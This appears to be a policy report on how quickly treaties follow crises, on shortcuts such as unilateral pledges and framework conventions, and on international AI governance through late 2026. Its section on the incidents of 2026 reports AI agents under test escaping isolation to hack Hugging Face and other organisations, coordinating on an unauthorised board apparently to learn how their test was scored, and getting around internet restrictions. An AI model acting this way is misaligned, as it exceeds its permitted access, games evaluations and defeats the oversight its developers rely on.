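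The ninth meeting ended on 13 November. Its chairs reported significant progress, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), but the annex is still unfinished. Members plan three more sessions between January and March 2027 and aim to adopt the annex that May. If they succeed, and ratification takes 2.2 years, the median found earlier for other treaties, the agreement would enter into force in summer 2029, more than nine years after the emergency began.

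The United States has left the WHO and takes no part in the talks. Instead, it is offering individual countries health aid in exchange for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute told KBIA that these deals could undermine the common system before it is set up. A country that has promised its samples to the United States has less to offer everyone else.

The same governments did amend the WHO's existing rules on outbreaks in June 2024, after about two years of work. The changes created a new level of alert for pandemics but did not require anyone to share a fixed part of their vaccines.

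### Will or capacity?

The table compares the six crises. It lists what governments offered or refused during the talks, so that readers need not infer political will from the result. Times run from the event to adoption, or to signature for the 1963 agreements. For ozone, the starting point is the May 1985 report.

| Crisis | Cross-border harm | Clear cause | Political will | Existing forum | Text or technical solution at hand | What followed |
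|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis (1962) | Danger of nuclear war | Yes | Soviet offer of inspections, American cut in the number demanded | Eighteen-Nation Committee | Complete draft of a partial ban | Hotline in 8 months, Partial Test Ban in 9 |
| Three Mile Island (1979) | None detected | Yes | Little interest in a treaty | IAEA | Safety guides, but no draft treaty | No treaty |
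| Ozone hole (1985) | Worldwide but gradual | Strongly suspected | Willingness to limit a profitable industry | UN Environment Programme | Framework treaty, with substitutes in development | Montreal Protocol in 28 months |
| Chernobyl (1986) | Much of Europe | Source known at once | Soviet proposal for a warning system and detailed disclosure | IAEA | Voluntary guidelines | Two conventions in 5 months |
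| Fukushima (2011) | Small | Yes | Refusal by some states to accept binding upgrades | IAEA and an existing safety treaty | Draft amendment | Voluntary plan in 6 months, declaration in 4 years |
| COVID-19 (2020) | Worldwide | Virus known, origin disputed | Promise of vaccines, but dispute over conditions | WHO | Outbreak rules, but no draft treaty | Pandemic Agreement in 5 years and 4 months, annex unfinished |

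Chernobyl is fairly good evidence that governments had lacked the will to agree on a treaty rather than the capacity. In 1985 the IAEA already had the guidelines, the same members and much the same staff, yet there was no treaty until 1986, when governments adopted two. According to the IAEA, Hungary's delegate told the special session it was sad that governments had needed a major accident to reach a consensus. The test ban gives similar evidence, because the Soviet Union rejected a draft in August 1962 and accepted much the same terms in July 1963.

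Fukushima shows that capacity alone does not produce a treaty. Governments had more capacity in 2011 than after Chernobyl in 1986, including a nuclear safety treaty that they could amend, but some did not want to pay for upgrades.

Capacity also matters. The experts in Vienna drafted two treaties in under four weeks, and the negotiators in Moscow needed only ten days, largely because others had already done the technical work. It seems likely that political will decides whether governments conclude a treaty at all, while capacity affects how long they take once they are willing. But the six cases provide better evidence about will than about capacity. Measuring the effect of capacity would require a crisis in which governments clearly wanted a treaty but had no forum or draft, and none of the six meets that description.

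COVID-19 comes closest to separating the effect of a forum from the effect of a draft, since the WHO was a strong forum but had no draft treaty. But its members also disagreed about who should get what, so the missing draft cannot by itself explain the delay. The ozone case does not separate the two factors either. Between 1985 and 1987, scientific assessments improved and officials held workshops on possible controls, while American industry and European governments became more willing to accept limits. Three Mile Island cannot show the effect of either factor, because other countries had suffered no harm and had little reason to want a treaty.

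Besides will and capacity, the time a treaty takes depends on how much it demands. After Chernobyl, governments took five months to agree to report accidents but eight years to accept even mild rules on safety, though both agreements were made through the same agency. The superpowers agreed to stop atmospheric tests in 1963, but the Comprehensive Test Ban came 33 years later. The WHO's members approved general duties to prepare for pandemics but postponed the annex that would oblige them to share valuable things.

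Post and colleagues define political will as support for a particular solution, so it makes little sense to ask whether a crisis created political will in general. A frightened government may be eager to act but choose the least demanding proposal and reject a more effective one. Montreal is the best counterexample among the six, because it imposed real costs on an industry. But the prospect of substitutes made those costs bearable, and the first version required only half the cuts that eventually proved necessary.

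### Other disasters

These six crises are well known partly because of what followed them, so they may be a misleading guide to how often disasters produce treaties. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, and six cases cover at most six of them. Several conditions also tend to occur together. For example, a disaster that harms many countries usually makes more governments willing to act. The table's entries also involve judgement by people who already know the outcome.

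How quickly treaties seem to follow disasters depends on which cases are chosen. The *Titanic* sank in April 1912, and states signed a convention on safety at sea 21 months later, in January 1914, although the First World War prevented it from entering into force as planned. In December 1984, a gas leak from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The International Labour Organization adopted a convention on preventing major industrial accidents eight and a half years later, in June 1993.

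Chesterman's examples have the same weakness. He traces the IAEA to the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but states did not approve its founding statute until October 1956, eleven years later. The bombings may have been necessary for the agency to exist, but they did not lead to it quickly. The Outer Space Treaty shows that states can move quickly without a disaster.

A better test would start with disasters rather than treaties. Researchers could list every industrial accident, epidemic and military confrontation above a certain size since 1945. Before looking up what governments agreed, they should record which proposals governments already had and how much each would have required of them. If proposals that required little succeeded as often without a prepared text as with one, preparation would matter less than Chernobyl suggests. If demanding proposals succeeded only where a text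 was ready, the case for preparing one in advance would be much stronger.

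## How have states reached agreements faster, and what did they give up?

States have cut years from treaty-making by skipping or postponing whichever step was delaying them. They have acted without a negotiated text, left reluctant governments out, put off the hard limits, or applied a treaty before their legislatures voted on it. These shortcuts usually led to later disputes over terms, left a great power outside the agreement, or made another round of talks necessary.

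### Matching unilateral steps

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched tactical nuclear weapons, which are shorter-range arms meant for the battlefield, and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. He said it would do this whatever the Soviet Union did, and invited Mikhail Gorbachev to follow. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and slightly extended them for Russia in January 1992. These promises are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

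The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991 were quick because each president wrote his own promise, so there was no joint text to bargain over and nothing for a legislature to ratify. Sokov and Potter's *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* describes small teams preparing the plans on both sides, with the US State Department shut out until the last moment. Both governments also felt urgency because the Soviet Union was breaking up after a failed coup in August 1991, and they worried about who would control the weapons in its outlying republics.

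The two sides gave up precision for speed. Both promised to move some warheads to "central storage", which the Americans took to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that could carry them. The Russians took it to mean any store run by the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. The presidents also promised to cut shares of their arsenals without saying how many weapons they had. From 1997 the two sides exchanged percentages through a NATO-Russia council, but even that stopped after the Kosovo war in 1999. Gorbachev had proposed talks on a binding treaty with inspections, but the United States was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union soon dissolved.

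Information about compliance is incomplete. The United States planned to finish by 1998 but did not finish until 2003, apparently because it lacked the money and facilities to dismantle warheads faster. In 2004 Russia announced that it had cut its tactical weapons by 75 per cent, but six months later it said it did not consider itself bound by the initiatives. Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely completed the promised cuts anyway, two or three years later. In 2018 Russia called the initiatives "fully relevant".

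In 2020 the American government concluded that Russia was breaking its promise to eliminate all nuclear warheads for its ground forces, which have missiles that can carry them. But a later State Department report found Russia in compliance with the initiatives, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns*. It is hard to say which judgement is right because there have never been any inspections.

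Sokov and Potter consider the initiatives a success, crediting them with removing at least 25,000 tactical weapons, a deeper cut than any treaty has achieved. Johnson adds that Britain and France responded with their own cuts. But these weapons had lost much of their purpose when the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance, dissolved that July, and Bush had said he would go ahead alone. The total therefore doesn't show how many weapons either country persuaded the other to give up.

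Later attempts to repeat the method worked less well. In November 2001 President George W. Bush wanted to cut long-range weapons without a formal agreement, but Vladimir Putin preferred a binding one. Six months later they signed a compromise, the Moscow Treaty, which was hardly longer than a joint statement. It had no inspections of its own, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. In 2013 President Obama suggested a joint declaration to lower New START's warhead limit by about a third without a Senate vote. Russia refused to discuss lower limits unless the talks also covered missile defences and long-range conventional weapons.

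### Leaving out the reluctant

In May 1996, governments working by consensus in Geneva agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but not to ban them. That October, Canada hosted a meeting of states that wanted a ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting them back to Ottawa to sign one before the end of 1997. Austria supplied a draft. Only states that had endorsed a complete ban could take part fully in the final conference, in Oslo. If they failed to reach consensus, two-thirds of them could adopt the text. The United States asked for an exception for mines in Korea and a delay of several years, but it found too little support and did not join the treaty.

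Norway began a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, after the Geneva forum failed in November 2006 to agree to negotiate a ban. Forty-six states signed its opening declaration. Johnson argues that in both campaigns the focus on injured civilians shifted the burden of justification onto governments that wanted to keep the weapons.

| | Mine Ban Convention | Convention on Cluster Munitions |
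|---|---|---|
| Process launched | October 1996 | February 2007 |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 |
| Entered into force | March 1999 | August 2010 |
| From launch to adoption | 11 months | 15 months |
| Ratifications needed | 40 | 30 |
| Military powers outside | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States | China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United States |

Both texts took far less time than the median of 2.7 years in the earlier sample. But the countries that haven't joined include those with the largest armies in the world. Neither convention has a permanent inspectorate, so members mainly rely on one another's annual reports. The cluster munitions convention also lets members fight alongside non-members that use the weapons, a provision that America's allies wanted.

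The bans still had results. Members of the Mine Ban Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stored mines, and legal trade in them has almost ended, even among states that never joined. But Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, including some that the United States supplied to Ukraine, and none of the three belongs to the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

The war also led some members to leave. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Mine Ban Convention between December 2025 and February 2026. That convention requires only six months' notice from a state that is not at war. A treaty that the great powers have not joined may therefore lose smaller members too, once they feel threatened by one of those powers.

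No universal ban was on offer, though, so it would be unfair to compare these bans with one. The United States and Russia took part in talks at the Geneva forum on weaker rules for cluster munitions, but the talks failed in 2011. Some supporters of the ban opposed those rules because they feared the rules would make the weapons acceptable again.

In 2017, a UN conference took less than four months to negotiate a treaty banning nuclear weapons. It adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined.

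### A framework first, limits later

States can also keep nearly every country in an agreement and postpone the expensive commitments. In a framework convention, they agree on a general aim, a duty to report and regular conferences, and leave binding limits to later agreements, often called protocols. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer followed its framework convention by only thirty months, but binding limits for the climate took much longer.

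Governments began negotiating the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in February 1991 and adopted it 15 months later, in May 1992, in time for a summit in Rio de Janeiro. It entered into force in March 1994. Its members promised to stabilise greenhouse gases at a level that would avoid dangerous interference with the climate. The United States opposed binding targets, so industrial countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

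Talks on real limits needed a new mandate, which members agreed in Berlin in 1995. The Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions for 2008 to 2012 to an average of about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, and gave developing countries no limits. To take effect, it needed 55 ratifications, including those of industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced over a third of those emissions. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, it could not take effect without Russia, which did not ratify it until November 2004.

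The limits became binding in February 2005, almost 13 years after governments adopted the framework. An amendment with new limits for 2013 to 2020 entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of that period.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 took effect in under eleven months. Each country chooses its own target and must submit a new one every five years, but has no legal duty to meet it. Negotiators kept the targets voluntary partly so that President Obama could join without asking the Senate. His successor, President Trump, withdrew the United States in November 2020 without asking the Senate either. The country rejoined in February 2021 and withdrew again in January 2026, when Trump also announced that it would leave the framework convention.

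Timing only the first text makes climate diplomacy look quick because it leaves out the later delay. The framework did not necessarily cause that delay. A treaty with binding limits would probably have taken much longer than 15 months in 1991, and might well have lost United States support at the start. The framework at least gave governments yearly meetings and a common way of counting emissions, both of which Kyoto used. It could not make the cuts cheaper or settle who should bear them.

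### Applying a treaty early

Under international law, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force, as Syria did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. They then don't have to wait for ratification, which took a median of 2.2 years in the earlier sample. The treaty's duties are normally binding while it applies provisionally, but a state can usually end them by announcing that it does not intend to join.

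The most successful example, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was meant to be temporary. Twenty-three countries signed it in October 1947, and eight of them began applying it on 1 January 1948 while they waited for a permanent trade organisation, which the US Congress never approved. Governments went on applying the agreement provisionally for 47 years, until the World Trade Organization replaced it. To start early, they let each other keep existing laws that conflicted with many of its rules, and some of those exceptions lasted for decades.

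Iran signed an agreement giving nuclear inspectors wider access in 2003 but never ratified it. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023), Iran carried out its terms until early 2006, then applied it provisionally from 2016 to early 2021 under the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran's parliament was not due to consider ratification until 2023, so provisional application gave inspectors five years of wider access that they would not otherwise have had. But Iran could also end that access almost at once, and it did so in early 2021, after the United States had abandoned the deal.

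Applying a treaty before ratifying it can also bind a government more tightly than it expected. Russia signed a treaty on energy investment in 1994, applied it provisionally and never ratified it. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal relied on that treaty to award about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company that the Russian state had broken up. Such a case may lead cautious governments to have their lawyers spend longer on a treaty's text before agreeing to apply it early.

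### Promises and end dates

Political commitments also avoid ratification. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*, written for members of the US Congress, notes that they may not require Senate action. One such commitment was the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The limits and inspections began six months after negotiations ended, but President Trump was able to withdraw in May 2018 without a vote in Congress.

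Avoiding ratification does not shorten the bargaining. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which 35 states accepted Europe's borders and promised to respect human rights, took two years to negotiate even though it was not legally binding. Non-binding agreements can also be hard to update if changes require consensus. European states exchange military information under the Vienna Document, which is non-binding and can be revised without ratification. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025) note in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* that the document has let states adapt their measures to changing conditions, but that the need for consensus has restricted substantial updates.

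Fella and colleagues regard binding treaties as the hardest agreements to reach and the most stable afterwards. The State Department's terms reflect part of the difference. It uses "compliance" for legal duties, whose violation may lead to legal remedies, but usually only "adherence" for political commitments. The gap in stability may be smaller in practice. In 2002 the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences, a decision that officials barely debated, according to Krepon (2021), a historian of arms control. Still, that treaty had lasted thirty years, while the United States stayed in the Iran deal for less than three.

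A fixed end date lets a state accept terms it would not accept permanently, and talks on agreements with an end date have taken about half as long as talks on open-ended ones. The drawback is that states have to negotiate again. The SALT I limits on long-range missiles lasted five years and expired in October 1977, before there was a successor, though both governments said they would keep to them anyway. The New START limits expired in 2026 with no such understanding.

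An approaching end date also gives the weaker members some leverage. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25 years ended in 1995, its members made it permanent. As part of the bargain, the states without nuclear weapons obtained the 1996 deadline for the test ban. They have not had the same leverage since, because the treaty no longer needs renewing.

### Does a weak agreement achieve anything?

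Most of these methods work partly by requiring less of states, and scholars disagree about whether that matters. In the early 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaties most of the time. They said violations usually result from unclear wording or a lack of money and skill, so help and discussion do more good than punishment.

In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that high compliance may show only that states sign treaties that require little of them. They measured an agreement's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a gas and would have cut this to 90 without a treaty. If the treaty's limit is 90, the country complies fully but cuts no more than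 it would have anyway. If the limit is 70 and the country only gets down to 75, it breaks the treaty but cuts an extra 15 tonnes. They also argued that states gain more by breaking deeper agreements, so those agreements need stronger punishments.

The Kyoto Protocol's first period fits this argument well. All 36 countries that took part throughout met their targets, nine of them with the help of emission credits bought from abroad. But Russia and Ukraine only had to keep their emissions from rising above 1990 levels, and those emissions had already fallen far below that when Soviet industry collapsed. That collapse accounts for most of the amount by which the 36 countries together beat their targets.

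The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives partly support each side of the debate. As Chayes and Chayes would expect, unclear wording caused the dispute over "central storage", and a shortage of dismantling capacity caused the American delays. Russia's announcement that it no longer felt bound is harder to explain that way. By the 1996 definition, the American half of the initiatives may have had little depth, since Bush would have acted alone. The Soviet half may have had more, if Gorbachev would not have gone so far without him.

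Defenders of modest agreements reply that states can strengthen them later. The Montreal Protocol first required states to halve their use of CFCs and later to phase them out completely, and nuclear inspectors gained wider powers after they failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme. But the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspections after half a century, and fossil-fuel emissions of carbon dioxide are more than 60 per cent higher than when the climate talks began. States clearly do strengthen some agreements, but it is unclear how often, because the examples people quote are mostly successes.

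It is also hard to tell whether the first weak agreement caused the later strong one. The superpowers kept testing underground after 1963, and the 1972 limits did not restrict the most important improvements in missiles. Deep cuts began in 1987. Krepon attributes them mainly to Reagan and Gorbachev, who both wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, and to the strain of military spending on the Soviet economy. The earlier treaties may have helped by giving officials practice and a shared vocabulary, but if Krepon is right, they were not the main reason for the cuts.

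The 1996 argument is limited because an agreement's depth can only be estimated, since nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty. A high compliance rate is weak evidence that a treaty works, but it is no evidence that the treaty is useless. The cost of the next step may be a better guide to whether a weak agreement will grow stronger. Substitutes for ozone-destroying gases soon made further cuts affordable, whereas replacing coal and oil remained expensive for decades.

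Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a 1998 article that a group that starts with its most willing members and admits others later can achieve deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the start. The Mine Ban Convention only partly supports this. It began with a complete ban and grew to more than 160 members without weakening the ban, but the largest military powers have not joined.

The table sets the six methods side by side.

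| Method | Time saved | Membership | Binding force | Verification | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching unilateral steps (1991) | No joint text and no ratification; Soviet reply in 8 days | Two states, with Britain and France acting separately | None | None | Russia disowned the promises in 2004, but dismantled warheads did not come back |
| Willing group (1997, 2008) | Opponents have no veto; texts in 11 and 15 months | Wide, without the main military powers | Full for members | Mostly members' own reports | Good until the war in Ukraine, then several withdrawals |
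| Framework first (1992) | Hard limits postponed; first text in 15 months | Almost universal | Weak until later agreements add limits | Reports at first | The forum has lasted, but the limits came late, and the United States rejected Kyoto and has twice left the Paris Agreement |
| Provisional application (1948, 2016) | No wait for ratification | States that choose to start early | Normally binding while it lasts | The same as in the treaty, if states apply that part | Easy to end; 47 years for trade, 5 for Iran |
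| Political commitment (1975, 2015) | No ratification, though talks can still take years | Any number | None in law | Possible, as in the Iran deal | Depends heavily on the next government |
| Fixed end date (1972, 2010) | Less at stake in the terms; talks about half as long in one sample | No direct effect | Full until the end date | As negotiated | Lapses unless the parties renew or replace it |

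## How fast have governments moved on AI so far?

By late November 2026, governments had finished one treaty devoted to AI, and it doesn't cover national defence. They had discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on them. After AI agents broke into an outside company's computers in July 2026, companies and governments reacted within weeks or months, but their responses were temporary pauses, voluntary rules and promises to talk.

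| Kind of step | Subject | Start | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding law | Council of Europe convention on AI | Talks began April 2022 | Adopted May 2024; apparently not in force in mid-June 2026 |
| Political commitments | AI summits | November 2023 | Fourth summit declaration, February 2026 |
| Political commitments | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced 25 September 2026 | Leaders discussed AI on 19 November 2026 |
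| Voluntary rules for companies | White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | No legal force |
| Talks | Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | Two more years of work agreed on 21 November 2026 |
| Advice and discussion | UN scientific panel and global dialogue | Created August 2025 | Panel appointed February 2026 |

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the European Union (EU). In 2019 it set up a committee to study whether AI needed a treaty, and a second committee began negotiating one in April 2022. According to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI*, all 46 members took part, along with the EU and eleven other governments, including those of Israel, Japan and the United States. China and Russia did not take part. The Council had expelled Russia in March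 2022.

The Council of Europe adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports. Formal talks took about 2.1 years, somewhat less than the median of 2.7 years for the eight agreements compared earlier. The work took more than four and a half years if counted from the first committee.

The talks were probably quick because the convention leaves governments so much choice. Members must assess the risks of AI, give people a way to complain, and make sure that its use respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But the convention excludes national defence, and no member has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. Members must address the risks from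 private companies, which build nearly all advanced AI, but each can decide whether to apply the convention's duties to them or take other measures.

Irish Tech News' *Council of Europe first ever global treaty on AI* lists ten signatories to the Council's AI convention on its first day, 5 September 2024, including Britain, the EU and the United States. The convention needs only five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and takes effect three to four months later, according to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

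Even so, ratification has been slow. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* reports that the EU ratified at a meeting in Moldova. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* dates this to 15 May 2026, two years after the convention was adopted. The database lists a signature by Albania on 15 June 2026 but no date on which the convention binds the EU, so it was apparently not in force by then. None of the ten other signatories listed alphabetically from Albania to Liechtenstein had ratified. The EU counts towards the five ratifications required, but not towards the three that must come from Council of Europe members. Because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries, apparently only 19 members could supply those three.

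### Autonomous weapons

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. States discuss them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same consensus forum that failed to ban landmines and cluster munitions. These talks are the longest-running attempt to agree on limits for any use of AI, though the subject overlaps only partly with advanced AI, since a drone can find a target with fairly simple software.

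UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* begins in 2013, when states agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts on lethal autonomous weapons the next year. After three such meetings, they set up a formal group in 2016 and asked it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations". The timeline lists 62 days of meetings from 2017 to 2023, about nine days a year, whereas the Conference on Disarmament met for about six months a year during the chemical weapons talks.

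More meeting days alone would probably not have been enough. The group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any other year on the list, and adopted no substantive report. Its main product until then was the eleven guiding principles from 2019.

In 2023 states gave the group a more specific task, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chairman, Robert in den Bosch, kept a rolling text, as the chemical weapons negotiators had done. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later 76 countries supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations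 Growing* (2026).

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon and affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control. Support for a treaty was growing, but Russia, the United States and some others got the cuts they insisted on because each had a veto. Human Rights Watch notes that the final version no longer mentions the design and development of the weapons, or whether their behaviour is predictable and explainable.

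The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had asked states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026. In den Bosch said in March that they would realistically miss this deadline, according to ThePrint. Finding a president for the conference that would decide what to do next had also been hard. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) records that the Eastern European states gave up their turn to nominate one. A Swiss diplomat, Julien Thöni, eventually took the job.

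That conference met from 16 to 21 November 2026. The month before, 163 states in a committee of the UN General Assembly had backed a call for negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, asked the conference to open negotiations. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but Israel, Russia and the United States opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the conference to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates finished after four in the morning.

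Countries at UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). Thöni told reporters that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The expert group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the way to a binding agreement was "still open" (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026).

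This is progress on the 2023 mandate, which asked only for elements of a possible instrument. The situation also resembles the chemical weapons talks of the early 1980s, when delegates could examine the issues but not negotiate a treaty. A majority of the parties wanted a mandate to negotiate, but the consensus rule prevented it. Some observers suggest taking the text to another forum, as campaigners did with landmines, but Russia and the United States could again stay out.

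### Summits and UN bodies

The AI summits have produced political commitments much faster. Britain announced the first in June 2023 and held it at Bletchley Park less than five months later. On 1 November, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories, including China and the United States, promised to keep cooperating but did not set any limits.

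At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a level they would set themselves. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration in Paris in February 2025, but Britain and the United States declined. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States, endorsed a declaration.

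More governments have joined the international AI summits, but the agenda has moved away from the dangers of AI. The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley was followed by the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, and attention to investment and to poorer countries' access to the technology grew. The number of governments that sign is therefore a poor measure of progress towards limits on AI. The Bletchley summit did lead to an international report on AI safety that is useful for later negotiators, in which scientists summarise the evidence on what AI systems can do and what could go wrong.

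In September 2024 the members of the United Nations agreed in principle to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. They took eleven more months to settle the details, which the General Assembly adopted in a resolution on 26 August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

The scientific panel assesses evidence but may not prescribe policy. The resolution scheduled the dialogue's first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue deals with military uses or has a mandate to negotiate a treaty. A trusted panel could shorten later arguments about the facts, but governments appear to have agreed to this one partly because it can't require anything of them.

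### The incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision.) OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep them isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

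METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, published its own investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim was apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked.

On 30 July another American company, Anthropic, disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that were set up wrongly, the earliest in April. It disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. That month OpenAI also said that its agents had probed American government websites. The sites OpenAI's agents hacked included one outside the United States, an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

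The table counts from 11 July, when the attack on Hugging Face began. The order of events does not prove that the attack caused each of these steps.

| Reaction | Date in 2026 | Days after 11 July | Who had to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training | 18 August | 38 | One company |
| Anthropic reports pausing some training and outside hacking tests | 31 August | 51 | One company |
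| United States and China announce an AI dialogue and incident channel | 25 September | 76 | Two governments |
| White House accord | 29 September | 80 | The president and six companies |
| Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI | 19 November | 131 | Two leaders |

The companies moved first because they could act alone, and they could also reverse their decisions. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. Within five days, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools such as a web browser. The Associated Press instead linked this second pause to the probing of government websites.

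On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord's main provisions call for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It needed no vote in Congress, which made it quick to conclude and leaves each company free to drop it.

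### The United States and China

The United States and China announced their dialogue at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They had been planning the visit since before July, so its date probably determined when the announcement came, although the incidents may have affected what the leaders discussed. Their officials had also met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI.

ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both promise to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again by or in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the American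 term.

Neither statement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and who would answer the hotline at each end. The researcher Christopher LaRoche gives a reason to settle this soon, which is that if American AI agents got into sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington would convince Beijing that no deliberate attack was under way. In July, nine days passed between the start of the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's finding that its own agents were probably behind it. A hotline between governments can't help much during such a gap unless companies also have to detect and report incidents quickly.

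Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had agreed on human control of military AI. He described the agreement in two ways, both reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow a drone to choose its own targets once a commander had ordered the operation.

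The US-China understanding on human control of military AI does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). By 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

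Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent in November 2024 when they said that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, which the White House published in writing. The 2026 version covers more weapons but is less definite. It is unclear whether the Shenzhen conversation was the exchange promised for November, or whether the incident channel is working yet.

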